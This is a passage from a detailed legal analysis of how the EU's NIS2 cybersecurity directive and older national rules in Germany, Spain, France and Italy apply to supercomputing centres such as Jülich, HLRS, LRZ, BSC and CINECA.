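Most of Germany's NIS2 rules are in a rewritten BSI Act, named after the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). A first bill lapsed with the early election of February 2025. The second, the Bundesregierung's (federal government's) *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie* (2025), came with an explanatory memorandum. Parliament passed it on 13 November 2025 with changes listed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der NIS-2-Richtlinie* (2025). The changes did not affect the definition of a research institution or the main tests for coverage, so the memorandum is still a guide to both.

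Section 28 sets out the two classes. A "besonders wichtige Einrichtung" (literally "particularly important institution") is an essential entity, and a "wichtige Einrichtung" is an important one. The size thresholds broadly follow the directive, but Germany added a condition to the general size rule that an organisation must offer goods or services to others for payment ("entgeltlich").

The directive has no such condition for data centre services. A German centre that offers everything free of charge could therefore fall outside the Act even if its data centre serves much of the country. It is doubtful whether the directive allows this, since member states may widen its scope but not narrow it.

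The German wording can also widen the law's scope. It requires an organisation to offer some goods or services for payment and to belong to a listed type, but it does not expressly say that the paid service must be the listed one. On a literal reading, a centre that charges for training courses but provides data centre services free of charge meets both conditions. A narrower reading, under which customers must pay for the listed service itself, seems closer to what the lawmakers intended. The BSI or a court would have to decide which reading applies.

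The memorandum also excludes from the cloud definition services whose resources are fixed in advance and cannot be changed, such as simple web hosting. Batch computing on a supercomputer differs from web hosting because a user can request ten processors for one job and ten thousand for the next, although the project's total allocation is usually fixed. This difference may not matter much, because the German definition of a data centre service refers to structures that provide "Datenverarbeitungsdienste" (data processing services). That fits a supercomputer hall better than a definition limited to renting out space and power.

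The Act copies the directive's definition of a research institution. In the memorandum, the federal government adds that a goal is probably "primary" once it exceeds 50 per cent of an organisation's activity. This test could be stricter than the directive's. If an institute spends 40 per cent of its effort on commercial research and 30 per cent on each of two other tasks, commercial research is its largest goal, but the institute would fail the German test. The memorandum is tentatively worded and does not bind the courts.

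Under section 28(3), an organisation may disregard business activities that are negligible relative to its business as a whole. A German organisation could therefore sell a little computing time every week for years and still rely on this exception. Finland's exception is narrower because it requires the activity to be both minor and occasional.

The Act does not set a percentage. In slides for a briefing on the new rules, the BSI (2026) suggests looking at the number of staff in the business area, its turnover and its balance sheet. Mentioning the activity in an organisation's statutes can count against treating it as negligible. Since the directive has no such exception for computing services, a court might apply the German exception sparingly.

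One of parliament's late changes supports a strict reading of "negligible". Parliament replaced the word with "a secondary activity" in a neighbouring provision on energy installations but kept it in section 28(3), so the two terms presumably mean different things. A university's computing service can be secondary to teaching and research without being negligible.

### Federal bodies and critical installations

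Section 29 has separate rules for the federal administration. They apply to federal authorities and to public-law IT providers that serve them. They can also apply to other federal public-law bodies and their associations, "regardless of their legal form", but only if the BSI orders this with the agreement of the responsible ministry.

The government had wanted to exempt all federal bodies except the Chancellery and the ministries from the general security duties in section 30. Parliament deleted that exemption and rewrote section 44, which now requires federal bodies to follow the BSI's minimum standards and IT-Grundschutz, its detailed catalogue of security measures. A federal body that does so also meets section 30, unless the Commission adopts stricter technical rules for its sector. The Act's fines do not apply to federal bodies.

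The Act also treats operators of critical installations as essential entities, whatever their size. An installation is critical only if it matters for supplying the general public in one of ten areas, which include energy, health, and information technology and telecommunications, but not research.

A large data centre can count as critical infrastructure in the information technology sector. When the Act took effect, the implementing ordinance set a threshold of 3.5 megawatts for data centres that house customers' equipment. JUPITER, the new supercomputer at Jülich, can draw more than 10 megawatts. However, the failure of the service must also threaten significant shortages or public safety, and a week without JUPITER would only delay research.

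### The BSI as supervisor

The BSI supervises organisations in every sector the Act covers, though special arrangements apply in some fields, such as energy and telecommunications. A covered centre must register within three months, giving its sector, contact details and public IP address ranges. It must also follow the directive's timetable for reporting significant incidents, which go to a joint office of the BSI and the federal civil protection agency.

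Operators of critical installations must submit evidence of compliance every three years, according to a fact sheet by the law firm GvW (2025). No other entities have to do so at fixed intervals, but the BSI can order individual essential entities to undergo audits by independent bodies. It can do the same to an important entity if facts suggest a breach.

Like Finland, Germany set its maximum fines at the lowest level the directive allows. Finland fines only intent or gross negligence, but Germany also fines ordinary negligence. A centre that carelessly leaves a required measure incomplete could therefore be fined in Germany but not in Finland, though the BSI would have to set the fine in proportion to the fault.

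### Forschungszentrum Jülich

| | Jülich | HLRS, Stuttgart | LRZ, Garching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal entity | Forschungszentrum Jülich GmbH, a company | University of Stuttgart | Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities |
| Research institution | Probably not | No, because it is an education institution | No, because its research is mainly not commercial |
| Digital infrastructure | Probably | Yes, unless the activity is negligible | Probably |
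| Federal administration | Only if the BSI orders it | No | No |
| Likely result | Essential entity | Essential entity or outside the Act | Essential entity |
| Basis | Jülich's own statement and inference | Inference | Inference |

Forschungszentrum Jülich is a limited company (GmbH), according to its job notice *System Engineer for IT-Security*. The federal government owns 90 per cent and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia 10 per cent. The company employs about 7,000 people in fields from energy to brain research, so it easily exceeds the size threshold.

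The centre told the public in April 2024 that NIS2 would bind it. According to the notice for an online talk by its information security officer, Bierschenk (2024), in *Wissenschaft online*, the centre would have to take strict security precautions "ab Herbst 2024" (from autumn 2024) because of NIS2, including better protection against attacks, specific security standards and keeping systems up to date. Bierschenk repeated the statement for a second talk that October.

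The date was wrong by more than a year, because Germany had no NIS2 act until December 2025. The notices also come from the communications department and give no legal reason, so they are weak evidence of Jülich's class, though good evidence that it was preparing for NIS2.

The research category probably does not cover Jülich. Under the government's test, more than half of the centre's activity would have to be aimed at commercial exploitation. Jülich does a lot of applied work, but it is publicly funded and has large programmes in physics and climate science, so it is unlikely to meet that threshold.

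Data centre services are the more likely basis. JUPITER and Jülich's other machines process data for scientists at many other institutions, so they are not in-house systems. Jülich meets the payment condition on a literal reading, even if it sells no computing time, because its division Project Management Jülich is paid to administer research funding for ministries. The narrower reading requires payment for the computing or the hosting. Companies that buy computing time would count, and so might the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which partly owns JUPITER and shares its costs. The negligible-activity exception would not exempt Jülich, since JUPITER is one of its largest projects, with a budget of about €500 million for the machine and its operation.

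Jülich might fall under the Act even without its supercomputers. Annex 1 lists companies that research and develop medicines, and Jülich develops radioactive tracers for brain scans. It could argue that this is negligible compared with its other work. If that argument failed, Jülich as a whole would be an essential entity, and the dispute over batch computing would not affect its classification.

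The BSI could also try to place Jülich under the federal rules by treating it as an "association", in company form, of the federal government and a state. This reading is possible but not obvious. It would replace the threat of fines with a duty to follow IT-Grundschutz. Without such an order, Jülich is a company that offers services to others and should count as an essential entity.

### HLRS at the University of Stuttgart

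The High-Performance Computing Center Stuttgart (HLRS) is a central institution of the University of Stuttgart and has no legal personality of its own. The university is therefore the entity that would have to register, and the relevant size is that of the university, which employs more than 5,000 people.

The Act can treat a department without legal personality as a separate entity, but only if it belongs directly to a territorial authority (the federation, a state or a municipality). Only the department's own staff and finances then count towards its size. HLRS does not appear to qualify, because it is part of the university, which is a public corporation in its own right and not a territorial authority.

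The research category excludes the university as an education institution. The federal administration rules do not apply either, because it is a state university.

That leaves digital infrastructure. HLRS provides computing to scientists throughout Germany and has worked with industry since the 1990s, partly through hww, a company set up with partners including Porsche. Selling computing time meets the payment condition on either reading, and the data centre definition covers the processing. Even if hww sells the time to the final customer, the university still provides the machine to hww, which is a separate company.

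The outcome then depends on whether this activity is negligible relative to the university's "Geschäftstätigkeit" (business activity). If that term includes all teaching and research, the activity is probably negligible, because HLRS accounts for a small share of the university's staff and its paid services for an even smaller one. If it includes only what the university sells, computing for industry could be a substantial part. The broader reading seems to fit the provision better, although the word suggests commerce. The provision compares an activity with everything the organisation does, and most of what a university does is teaching.

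The BSI's indicators are mixed. The share of staff favours the university, but the German and Baden-Württemberg governments fund HLRS specifically as a national centre, and its two latest machines, Hunter and Herder, have a joint budget of €115 million. Such a centre is hard to call negligible, although the hours it sells to companies could be. It is probably better to read the exception as applying to the listed service as a whole, including free academic computing, which would make HLRS too large to count as negligible, though a university lawyer could reasonably disagree.

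If the activity counts, the whole university becomes an essential entity. Section 30 applies to the systems an organisation uses to provide its services, while the directive also mentions its "operations". A court would probably read Section 30 in line with the directive, and the Act would then cover the university's other systems as well as its supercomputer.

### LRZ at the Bavarian Academy

The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) in Garching is an institute of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences and Humanities, which is the legal entity. The Academy is a public corporation that also edits dictionaries and historical sources and studies glaciers. Little of its research aims at commercial use, so it would not meet the definition of a research organisation whether or not it counts as an education institution.

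The case for digital infrastructure is the strongest of the three. The LRZ is both a national supercomputing centre and the computing centre for Munich's universities. Its customers include the city's two large universities, which are legally separate from the Academy. The equipment housing in its fee catalogue counts as a data centre service even on the narrow reading, and the fees satisfy the payment condition.

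The Academy can hardly call this negligible, since the LRZ employs around 300 people and is by far its largest institute. That headcount probably also puts the Academy above the 250-staff threshold for an essential entity, although the law counts full-time equivalents.

HLRS and the LRZ do similar work, and the law treats them differently mainly because of their parent institutions. A computing centre that would be a minor department at a university with 5,000 employees makes up a large part of an academy with a few hundred. The risks to the machines and their users don't justify the different treatment.

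The LRZ has held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate since 2019, so it would not have to build its information security management from scratch. Neither the certificate nor the fee catalogue settles the Academy's legal status.

### What the states can change

Germany's sixteen states (Länder) are responsible for universities and their own administrations. The BSI Act relies largely on the federal power to regulate the economy, which may explain why one of its criteria is whether an organisation offers goods or services for payment. A state that wanted to cover its universities as such would have to use the directive's option to include education institutions.

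In November 2023 the IT Planning Council, in which the German states coordinate with the federal government, recommended leaving education institutions and local authorities out of the states' NIS2 rules. A year later, Schulmann (2024) told the Bundestag in *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf des NIS2-Umsetzungsgesetzes* that the states had exempted both.

State security law still matters for a university that the BSI Act does not cover:

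- **Baden-Württemberg** has had a Cybersecurity Act since 2021. It created a state cybersecurity agency, which collects information about incidents, warns public bodies and helps them respond.
- **Bavaria's** Digital Act of 2022 requires public authorities to take appropriate security measures and write security plans. A separate state office for IT security advises them. As a public corporation under state supervision, the Academy appears to be within the law's scope, but the law is about administrative activity, and running a supercomputer for physicists may not be that.
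- **North Rhine-Westphalia's** rules for universities and state authorities have little bearing on Jülich, because it is a company with a federal majority owner. They matter to the state's universities, many of whose researchers have accounts there.

These state rules rely on advice and oversight within the public sector, where the BSI Act threatens fines in the millions.

A state can exempt a supercomputing centre from the BSI Act only under the strict conditions of section 28(9). The organisation must be a dependent unit of a territorial authority, or a legal person in which only territorial authorities other than the federation have a stake. Its purpose must be to provide services to public administrations, and comparable state rules that refer to section 28(9) must apply to it. These conditions fit a state's central IT provider. Jülich does not qualify because the federal government owns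 most of it. HLRS and the LRZ do not qualify because their parent institutions are self-governing corporations and their main users are scientists.

In an especially serious case, the BSI may also help organisations that the Act does not regulate to restore their systems, if they ask. Under the Act, an attack on a state body is normally a good enough reason to help. Parliament also added the states to those whom the BSI advises and warns, as the Bundesrat, which represents them, had requested in a Deutscher Bundestag document on the bill. A university hit by an attack like that of May 2020 could therefore receive federal help even if it had no federal duty to prevent the attack.

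### The dispute over research

Haya Schulmann, a professor of computer science in Frankfurt, made the main case for including research in the 2024 bill. The Social Democrats had proposed Schulmann as an expert for the interior committee's hearing on 4 November 2024 (Deutscher Bundestag, *Protokoll der 90. Sitzung*, 2024). In the submission, Schulmann argued that the bill left out all universities and every non-university research society except Fraunhofer, which specialises in applied research for industry. Schulmann called this unjustified and counterproductive, and pointed to the growing number of attacks on research institutions and to studies that found them highly vulnerable.

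Schulmann wanted research institutions to count as important entities by default, with exceptions based on size and risk. That would have covered the Max Planck institutes, for example, whose basic research the definition excludes. The criticism still applies to the enacted law, because the 2025 bill kept the definition and the 50 per cent test.

Schulmann's statement was about the research category, and it is too broad if read as describing who is outside the Act altogether. An organisation outside that category can still qualify as a cloud or data centre provider, as Jülich and the Academy probably do. There is a gap in coverage for institutes and universities that compute only for themselves.

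Schulmann also warned that attackers use poorly protected public administrations to reach others. Universities pose the same problem for supercomputing centres, whose users mostly connect from computers the centres do not manage.

The government did not answer these points in its two-sentence memorandum on the definition. One sentence states that the definition transposes the directive, and the other gives the 50 per cent test. The government's estimate of the law's benefits could not have supported the case for including research either, because it relied on a survey that, as Schulmann had pointed out, leaves out damage to universities and research institutions. The government took the survey's figures for cyber damage to German companies, assumed that the new duties would prevent half of that damage, and arrived at €3.6 billion a year for 14,500 companies.

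The best argument for the government's position is constitutional. Schulmann accepted that the federal act could not change the division of responsibilities between the federation and the states, and most universities belong to the states. This does not explain why the government kept to the directive's minimum for research societies, many of which are private associations or companies that the federation could have covered.

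The 2025 bill let the BSI order large telecommunications providers to help remove malicious software from affected systems. In its opinion on the bill, the BSI considered these powers too weak for comprehensive protection against cybercriminals and noted that they did not cover universities. Parliament removed the size threshold of 100,000 customers and let the BSI send clean-up commands itself. But the provider must still offer a public telecommunications service, which a university network might not do.

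AG KRITIS, an independent group of specialists in critical infrastructure, has objected that large research facilities do not count as critical. Its demand goes further than Schulmann's, because operators of critical installations must run systems that detect attacks and submit evidence of their security every three years. Jülich would therefore face regular checks even if the BSI never chose to inspect it. But the category exists to protect supplies to the public, and the same supercomputer may both produce flood warnings, which would fit that purpose, and simulate galaxies, which would not.

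The group was able to argue its case again when Germany prepared the KRITIS umbrella act, which transposes the companion directive on resilience. In its statement of 27 November 2025, AG KRITIS (2025) complained that the government had apparently ignored every association's earlier submissions. The act appeared in the federal law gazette on 16 March 2026. Under the directive, organisations that a state has identified as critical must assess risks, take resilience measures and report significant incidents (Schmidt, 2026).

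The German Rectors' Conference (HRK, 2025), which represents the universities, wrote that security authorities rate the threat to universities as extremely high and that every university will suffer damage sooner or later. It named ransomware and espionage among the current threats.

ZKI, the association of university computing centres, has concentrated on practical preparation. Its security working group and the BSI are developing a model plan for keeping a university running after an attack until normal service returns. The recommendations are voluntary, and each university can adapt them to its own procedures.

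## Spain and France: older national rules while transposition is late

Neither Spain nor France has an NIS2 law, and the Commission took both to court over this in July 2026. Their supercomputing centres still have security duties under older national rules. Spain's National Security Framework binds the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) because the centre is a public body. In France, a state security policy applies to the centres, and some of their machines may also fall under rules for sensitive research or defence.

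### The Barcelona centre's legal form

BSC is a consortium in which the Spanish government holds 60 per cent, the Catalan government 30 per cent and the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya 10 per cent. Under Spain's Law 40/2015 on the public sector, a consortium is a public-law body with its own legal personality, attached to one of its participating administrations. BSC is therefore a separate legal entity, unlike the centre at Stuttgart.

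BSC's tender notices support this. TED's *España* (2025), an EU procurement notice for guarding BSC's premises, lists the buyer as a public-law body controlled by a state authority. The BOE's *Anuncio de licitación* (2024), published in Spain's official gazette, lists a tender for cybersecurity work at BSC under the science ministry. Buyers fill in such notices themselves, so BSC's statutes would be better evidence, but nothing in the notices conflicts with the consortium form.

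### Whom the National Security Framework binds

Spain's National Security Framework (Esquema Nacional de Seguridad, ENS) dates from 2010. Its current version is BOE's *Real Decreto 311/2022* (2022), a government decree. Article 2 applies it to the whole public sector as defined in Law 40/2015, including consortia and public universities. It applies regardless of a body's size or the type of service it provides, so a public supercomputing centre is covered whether or not its batch queue counts as a cloud service.

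On its web page *Certifications*, BSC presents its certification as compliance with the decree, and it does not seem to dispute that the framework applies to its work. It could argue that the framework covers public administration and not research, since the 2010 version was about electronic government and Article 1 of the current decree refers to data and services that bodies manage "en el ejercicio de sus competencias" (in exercising their powers). That argument would be weak, because the governments that set up BSC gave it the task of providing supercomputing to researchers.

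The decree also binds private companies contracted to provide services that public bodies need to exercise their powers. Tender documents must require these contractors to prove that the systems they use conform to the framework, and the requirement extends to the contractors' suppliers where a risk analysis shows the need. A manufacturer that maintains a supercomputer remotely could therefore have direct duties under the decree, whereas under NIS2 the centre would have to impose them by contract.

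Article 30 of the decree allows "specific compliance profiles", which are sets of measures adapted to one sector. MetaRed's *Adecuacion en las Universidades del marco legislativo español en materia de Ciberseguridad*, a guide from a network of university IT departments, points public universities to this article. A profile for supercomputing centres would also be possible, and could address difficulties such as users compiling their own software.

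### Categories, audits and incident reports

The framework requires each body to rate how much damage an incident could do to a system's confidentiality, integrity, traceability, authenticity and availability. Traceability, which NIS2 does not list, means being able to establish who did what. The highest of the five ratings determines the category of the whole system.

| Category | Worst possible damage | Proof of conformity | Interval |
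|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Limited | Self-assessment and a declaration, or a voluntary audit and certificate | Every two years |
| Medium | Serious | Audit and certificate | Every two years |
| High | Very serious | Audit and certificate | Every two years |

A body must also order an extra audit if it changes a system enough that the required security measures could change. Replacing one supercomputer with another would probably qualify. The staff who run a basic system may do the self-assessment themselves.

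Other duties apply in every category. Each body with its own legal personality needs a formally approved security policy. The person responsible for security must not also run the system, and normally neither that person nor the one who runs it may be the other's superior. At a supercomputing centre, the head of operations therefore cannot also decide whether an urgent patch can wait until a long training run ends. The body must analyse its risks with an internationally recognised method, and it may omit some minimum requirements for systems without significant risks.

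Public bodies report incidents with a significant impact to the National Cryptologic Centre (CCN), which is part of Spain's intelligence service. The CCN's response team, CCN-CERT, coordinates the technical response and assesses whether affected systems can safely go back online. A 2018 technical instruction requires reports of incidents ranked high, very high or critical on a national scale. The decree sets no deadline in hours, although national guidance asks for the first report immediately. After intrusions like those of May 2020, a Spanish centre would have to contact CCN-CERT, but no 24-hour deadline would apply.

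The framework has no fines. It relies on audits, reports to the CCN and pressure from within the administration, which may not be enough to make an unwilling body spend money.

### BSC's certificate

The CCN certified BSC on 14 June 2024, after an audit report dated 19 May. Centro Criptológico Nacional's *Certificación de Conformidad* (2024) covers the systems behind three groups of services:

- public supercomputing services
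- public cloud computing services
- internal and external IT services.

The scope of BSC's certificate includes supercomputing itself, so it is hard to read as excluding the login nodes or the shared file system. The scope of CSC's ISO certificate in Finland is less clear, because "LUMI hosting" could mean the building or the whole machine.

However, all the systems are in the basic category, which requires 52 of the framework's 73 measures. Higher categories also require stricter versions of some measures. By rating all five properties as basic, BSC has judged that even a leak of confidential files would do only limited damage. That may be right for most research data, much of which ends up in public archives. It is harder to accept for a company's unreleased model or for patient records, unless BSC keeps them elsewhere or a separate agreement protects them.

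The certification company Applus+'s *Certificado de Conformidad con el Esquema Nacional de Seguridad* puts systems of the nearby Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona in the medium category, a higher standard than the one met by the certified systems behind BSC's supercomputer, one of the largest in Europe. The comparison shows that a system's category does not depend on the size or price of the computer. BSC may still have chosen the right category, because a university's administrative systems may hold exam results and staff files whose alteration would do serious harm.

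BSC obtained a certificate, although the basic category requires only a self-assessment. The certificate was due for renewal on 14 June 2026, so a user who needs proof of current conformity should ask for a newer one.

### Spain's law from 2018

Royal Decree-law 12/2018, which transposed the 2016 directive in Spain, also remains in force. NIS2 repealed that directive in October 2024, but not the national laws based on it.

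The 2018 law covers essential services in the sectors that Spain's critical infrastructure law calls strategic, including research facilities, which the 2016 directive did not cover. The state must first designate an organisation as an operator of essential services, and its catalogue of critical infrastructure is secret, so it is not public whether BSC has been designated. If it has, the 2018 law requires it to make an immediate first report of serious incidents. The law allows fines of up to €1 million, although public administrations face corrective orders instead.

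The law also covers cloud providers of at least medium size. BSC's public cloud could count as a cloud service, but only if someone normally pays for it. The same question about payment arises under NIS2. Being covered would make little practical difference to security measures because, according to the preamble to the 2022 decree, the implementing rules for the 2018 law use the framework's catalogue as their reference.

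### The Spanish draft law

Spain's cabinet approved the preliminary draft of a new cybersecurity law on 14 January 2025 (esmartcity.es, 2025). The Interior Ministry's impact memorandum on the law, *Memoria del análisis de impacto normativo* (2024), dates from November 2024. The draft, Ministerio del Interior's *Anteproyecto de Ley de Coordinación y Gobernanza de la Ciberseguridad*, would create a National Cybersecurity Centre as the single competent authority and go well beyond the directive's minimum for public research.

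Three provisions matter for supercomputing. Article 3(2)(e) covers public-sector entities of any size. Article 3(2)(g) covers universities and research centres "en asuntos o proyectos de investigación" (in matters or research projects) related to the critical sectors. Article 4(1)(d) makes the public bodies attached to the state and regional administrations essential entities, unless a regulation or a reasoned decision by the supervising authority provides otherwise.

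BSC would therefore be an essential entity by default, whether or not its batch queue counted as a cloud service and no matter who paid for the computing time.

The draft law is less clear about universities. Point (g) suggests that the law would apply only to some of their projects, such as research on power grids, and not to a history department. But public universities are also part of the public sector, so point (e) seems to cover them completely. The two points are consistent only if (g) is an exception to (e) for universities, or if (g) exists mainly for private universities and research centres, and the draft does not specify which.

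Covering a supercomputer project by project would also be hard, because projects related to the critical sectors share its login nodes and file system with all the others.

An introductory phrase also limits both points to entities in the draft's two annexes. On a strict reading, point (g) would apply only to universities that belong to a listed sector, and it would do little more for them than remove the size threshold. The ministry presumably wanted a wider effect, since it mentioned universities.

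The draft's general size rule is narrower than the directive's. It requires both 50 staff and more than €10 million in turnover or assets, whereas 50 staff are enough under NIS2. This would not affect BSC, since public bodies are covered whatever their size, but a private computing company with 80 employees and low turnover and assets could fall outside the law even though the directive covers it.

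In May 2025 the official gazette still described the text as a preliminary draft going through the procedure (BOE, 2025). Royal Decree 806/2026 dissolved parliament in October 2026 (Feito Iglesias, *Disolución de las Cortes*, 2026), so a new government would have to submit a bill whatever stage the text had reached.

### The French resilience bill

France's bill on the resilience of critical infrastructure and cybersecurity is much closer to adoption. It transposes NIS2 together with the companion directive on resilience and a directive on the financial sector. L'Informaticien's *La transposition de NIS 2 reportée à nouveau* attributed another postponement in July 2026 mainly to this combination and a crowded parliamentary agenda. The National Assembly debated the bill in November, more than a year after a special committee adopted it. There was room in the agenda only because deputies were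 preparing to reject the revenue part of the 2027 budget, according to LCP's *Comment le rejet du budget 2027 pourrait débloquer l'examen d'une loi* (2026).

France's government intended to use the education option, which Finland chose not to use and Germany left to its states. The original French bill, from October 2024, classed teaching institutions that carry out research as important entities, which would cover practically every French university. It also classed state administrations and many of their public establishments as essential entities. Both chambers have since amended the text, so a university cannot be sure of its status until they agree on a common version.

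LCP reports that companies, agencies and local authorities could face penalties under the Assembly's version of the bill. The bill also strengthens the inspection powers of ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, which was the target of one of the recent attacks.

Loupia (2026) reported in *Projet de loi NIS 2*, on the day of the vote, that ANSSI could also order an organisation to tell its users about an attack, or could announce the attack itself. In individual cases, this could close the gap that NIS2 leaves for research groups when an intruder copies their files but the service keeps running.

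### What already binds the French centres

The three main operators have different legal forms. GENCI, a company jointly owned by the French state, research bodies and universities, buys much of the equipment, but the operators run it.

| Machines | Operator | Legal entity |
|---|---|---|
| Jean Zay, near Paris | IDRIS | CNRS, the national research organisation |
| Adastra, Montpellier | CINES | CINES itself, an administrative public establishment |
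| Joliot-Curie and military machines, south of Paris | CEA | CEA, the atomic and alternative energies commission |

The French prime minister issued the state information security policy (Politique de sécurité des systèmes d'information de l'État, PSSIE) as a circular in July 2014. It applies to ministries and the public establishments they supervise, including the CNRS, CINES and the CEA. It contains rules on access control, patching, logging and physical security, and calls for an annual security review by each organisation. Organisations report serious incidents through a chain of security officers to the ministry and ANSSI.

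A circular instructs the administration and does not create offences, so a centre that ignored it could expect trouble from its ministry but not a fine. A decree of April 2022 on the digital security of the state and its public establishments gives the arrangement a firmer legal basis, mainly by specifying who is responsible for security.

France also protects its "scientific and technical potential" through a system known as the PPST. The system is meant to stop foreign states and others from acquiring knowledge that could harm the country's economic interests, strengthen foreign arsenals, or help weapons proliferation or terrorism. A minister can declare a laboratory a restricted zone (zone à régime restrictif, ZRR). Anyone who wants to work there, including a visiting doctoral student, needs permission from the head of the institution, who can give it only after the ministry has examined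 the request.

These zones can include remote access to computer systems. If a supercomputer is in such a zone, its operator has to vet account holders as well as people who enter the building. NIS2 requires staff security and access control, but it does not require a ministry to approve individual scientists.

Entering the closed premises of a restricted zone without permission is a criminal offence, punishable by up to six months in prison and a €7,500 fine. The penalty applies to the intruder, not to a centre with poor security. Separately, interministerial instruction 901 requires organisations under the PPST to formally approve sensitive systems before using them, after an assessment of the remaining risks.

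Decisions on restricted zones determine whether the regime applies to all of Jean Zay or Adastra or only to certain projects on them, but the state does not generally publish these decisions. Users may learn more about whether the regime applies to them from the centre's account application form than from the legislation.

Under the French Defence Code, the state can designate "operators of vital importance" in twelve sectors, one of which is space and research. These operators must follow ANSSI's security rules on their most important systems, report incidents without delay and accept inspections at their own expense. Managers who do not comply after a formal warning can be fined €150,000, and the organisation €750,000. The list of operators is confidential. The CEA, which designs France's nuclear warheads, is probably on it, but the designation need not cover its civilian supercomputers.

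The CEA runs its weapons simulations on separate machines, where the rules on classified information apply. Those rules are far stricter than NIS2. The machines do not share login nodes with the open ones, so the CEA avoids much of the difficulty of running a mixed military and civilian system.

### How the older rules compare with NIS2

| | Spain's framework | French state policy | French vital operators | NIS2 |
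|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | The whole public sector and many contractors | Ministries and their public establishments | Operators the state designates | Listed types of organisation, mostly from medium size |
| Audit | Every two years, or a self-assessment for basic systems | Yearly internal review | When the state asks | When an authority orders one or national law sets a schedule |
| First incident report | No deadline in hours | No deadline in hours | Without delay | Within 24 hours |
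| Penalty | No fine | No fine | Up to €150,000 for managers and €750,000 for the organisation | Maximum of at least €10 million or €7 million, depending on class |

Spain's framework covers research better than NIS2 does, because it applies even to a public university whose cluster serves only its own staff. It also has a fixed audit cycle. However, BSC's category would let the centre assess itself, whereas under NIS2 an outside authority could inspect it at any time if it were an essential entity.

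The French rules are harder to compare because the strictest depend on confidential decisions. A centre covered only by the state policy has lighter duties than an essential entity under NIS2, but one that is also in a restricted zone must control its users more closely than NIS2 requires.

NIS2's largest additions would be its deadlines and penalties, but these may make less difference than the table suggests. A Spanish centre that needs CCN-CERT's help after a break-in already has good reason to call within a day, and states seldom gain much by fining organisations they fund.

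### Can the directive bind a public centre by itself?

An untransposed directive can impose some duties on a public body, but not on a private company. Once the deadline has passed, provisions that are unconditional and sufficiently precise can have direct effect, which means that a national court must apply them even without a national law. In *Marshall* (1986), the EU Court of Justice held that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on an individual, but that an employee could rely on one against a public health authority, because a state should not benefit from its own failure to transpose.

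The Court defines the state broadly. In *Foster* (1990) it included British Gas, then a nationalised company, and in *Farrell* (2017) it made clear that a body can qualify because the state controls it, even if it has no special powers. BSC, the CNRS, CINES and the CEA should all meet this test.

In those cases, private people relied on a directive against a public body. With NIS2, the claimant is more likely to be another part of the state, such as a cybersecurity authority. *Portgás* (2013) deals with this situation. Portugal wanted a gas distributor to repay EU money because it had bought meters without following a procurement directive that Portugal had not yet transposed. The Court held that state authorities can rely on such a directive against a company if it provides a public service under state control and has special powers. The Court reasoned that it would make little sense to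 require such bodies to comply while preventing the authorities from enforcing the rules.

So the answer depends on whether NIS2's provisions are precise enough, and they vary:

- **Incident reporting** is the strongest candidate. Article 23 specifies what a centre must report and within how many hours. A centre could object that the state still has to choose between the CSIRT and the supervising authority as the recipient, although both countries already have national response teams.
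- **Security measures** are more doubtful. "Appropriate and proportionate" leaves much to judgement, but a court could still find that a centre with no incident procedures at all had fallen below the minimum in Article 21.
- **The education option** cannot have direct effect, because it depends on a choice that the government has not made. A French university that is covered only through this option has no NIS2 duties yet.
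- **Inspections and fines** need national law. The directive tells states to create these powers and leaves the maximum fine to them, above a minimum.

No court appears to have applied these principles to NIS2. A public centre that provides cloud or data centre services would be wise to send an early warning within 24 hours anyway, since this takes little effort and avoids a dispute over whether it had to. Even if a court found that BSC had a duty to report, no authority could fine it under NIS2 for not reporting. In *Kolpinghuis Nijmegen* (1987), the Court also ruled that an untransposed directive cannot by itself create or increase criminal liability.

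Since *Marleasing* (1990), national courts have had to interpret existing national law in line with a directive as far as that law's wording allows. A Spanish court deciding whether an incident had a "significant impact" under the National Security Framework could therefore look to the definition in NIS2, but it could not read a 24-hour deadline into a decree that does not contain one.

A research group whose files were stolen would probably fail if it sued the state for transposing NIS2 late. *Francovich* (1991) allows such claims only if the directive was meant to give rights to individuals, and NIS2 mostly protects the public's interest in working services and gives users few rights of their own.

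## Italy, Sweden, the Netherlands, Czechia, Switzerland and Norway

Italy, Sweden, the Netherlands and Czechia have NIS2 laws in force, unlike Spain and France, and each has chosen to cover at least some of its universities. Of their national supercomputing centres, only the Czech one, in Ostrava, is part of a university covered for doing research. The Italian and Dutch centres are separate organisations, and the Swedish centre belongs to a state university, a category that Sweden's version of the education option leaves out. The status of these three centres depends mainly on whether they provide cloud or data centre services.

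Switzerland and Norway are outside the EU. Switzerland requires universities to report cyberattacks but has no equivalent of the other NIS2 duties. Norway applies a law based on the 2016 NIS Directive.

### Italy: CINECA and Leonardo

Italy was one of the few countries to transpose NIS2 on time. Its law, Legislative Decree 138/2024 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Decreto Legislativo 4 settembre 2024, n. 138*, 2024), took effect on 16 October 2024, the day before the EU deadline.

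The decree has a fourth annex for types of organisation that the directive does not list. According to an Italian Senate report on the draft decree, this annex includes education institutions that carry out research, in-house companies, and companies that public bodies control or hold shares in. Parliament had asked for the education institutions to be included when it passed the law authorising the government to transpose the directive.

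Organisations can come under the Italian decree in two ways, according to slides from the Cuneo chamber of commerce (Camera di Commercio di Cuneo, 2025). Those that meet objective criteria, mostly a listed sector and at least medium size, are covered automatically, and the national cybersecurity agency, ACN, can identify others. Universities seem to belong to the second group, because Certifico, an Italian compliance website, adds notes about identification by ACN to its list of these other organisations. If so, an Italian university has no duties under the decree as a university until ACN has identified it. The original French bill would have covered nearly every university without this step.

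CINECA, which operates the Leonardo supercomputer in Bologna, is a consortium of universities, research bodies and ministries. It has its own legal personality, so its members' status does not determine its own. It awards no degrees, and its main task is to provide computing and software, so neither the education category nor the research category fits it well.

CINECA fits the digital infrastructure sector much better. Besides running Leonardo, it sells Italian universities online software for student records, payroll and accounting. These services look like cloud computing, whether or not Leonardo's batch queue does. CINECA also employs far more than 250 people, so it should automatically be an essential entity. This is an inference from the definitions, and CINECA or ACN could settle the question by publishing the classification.

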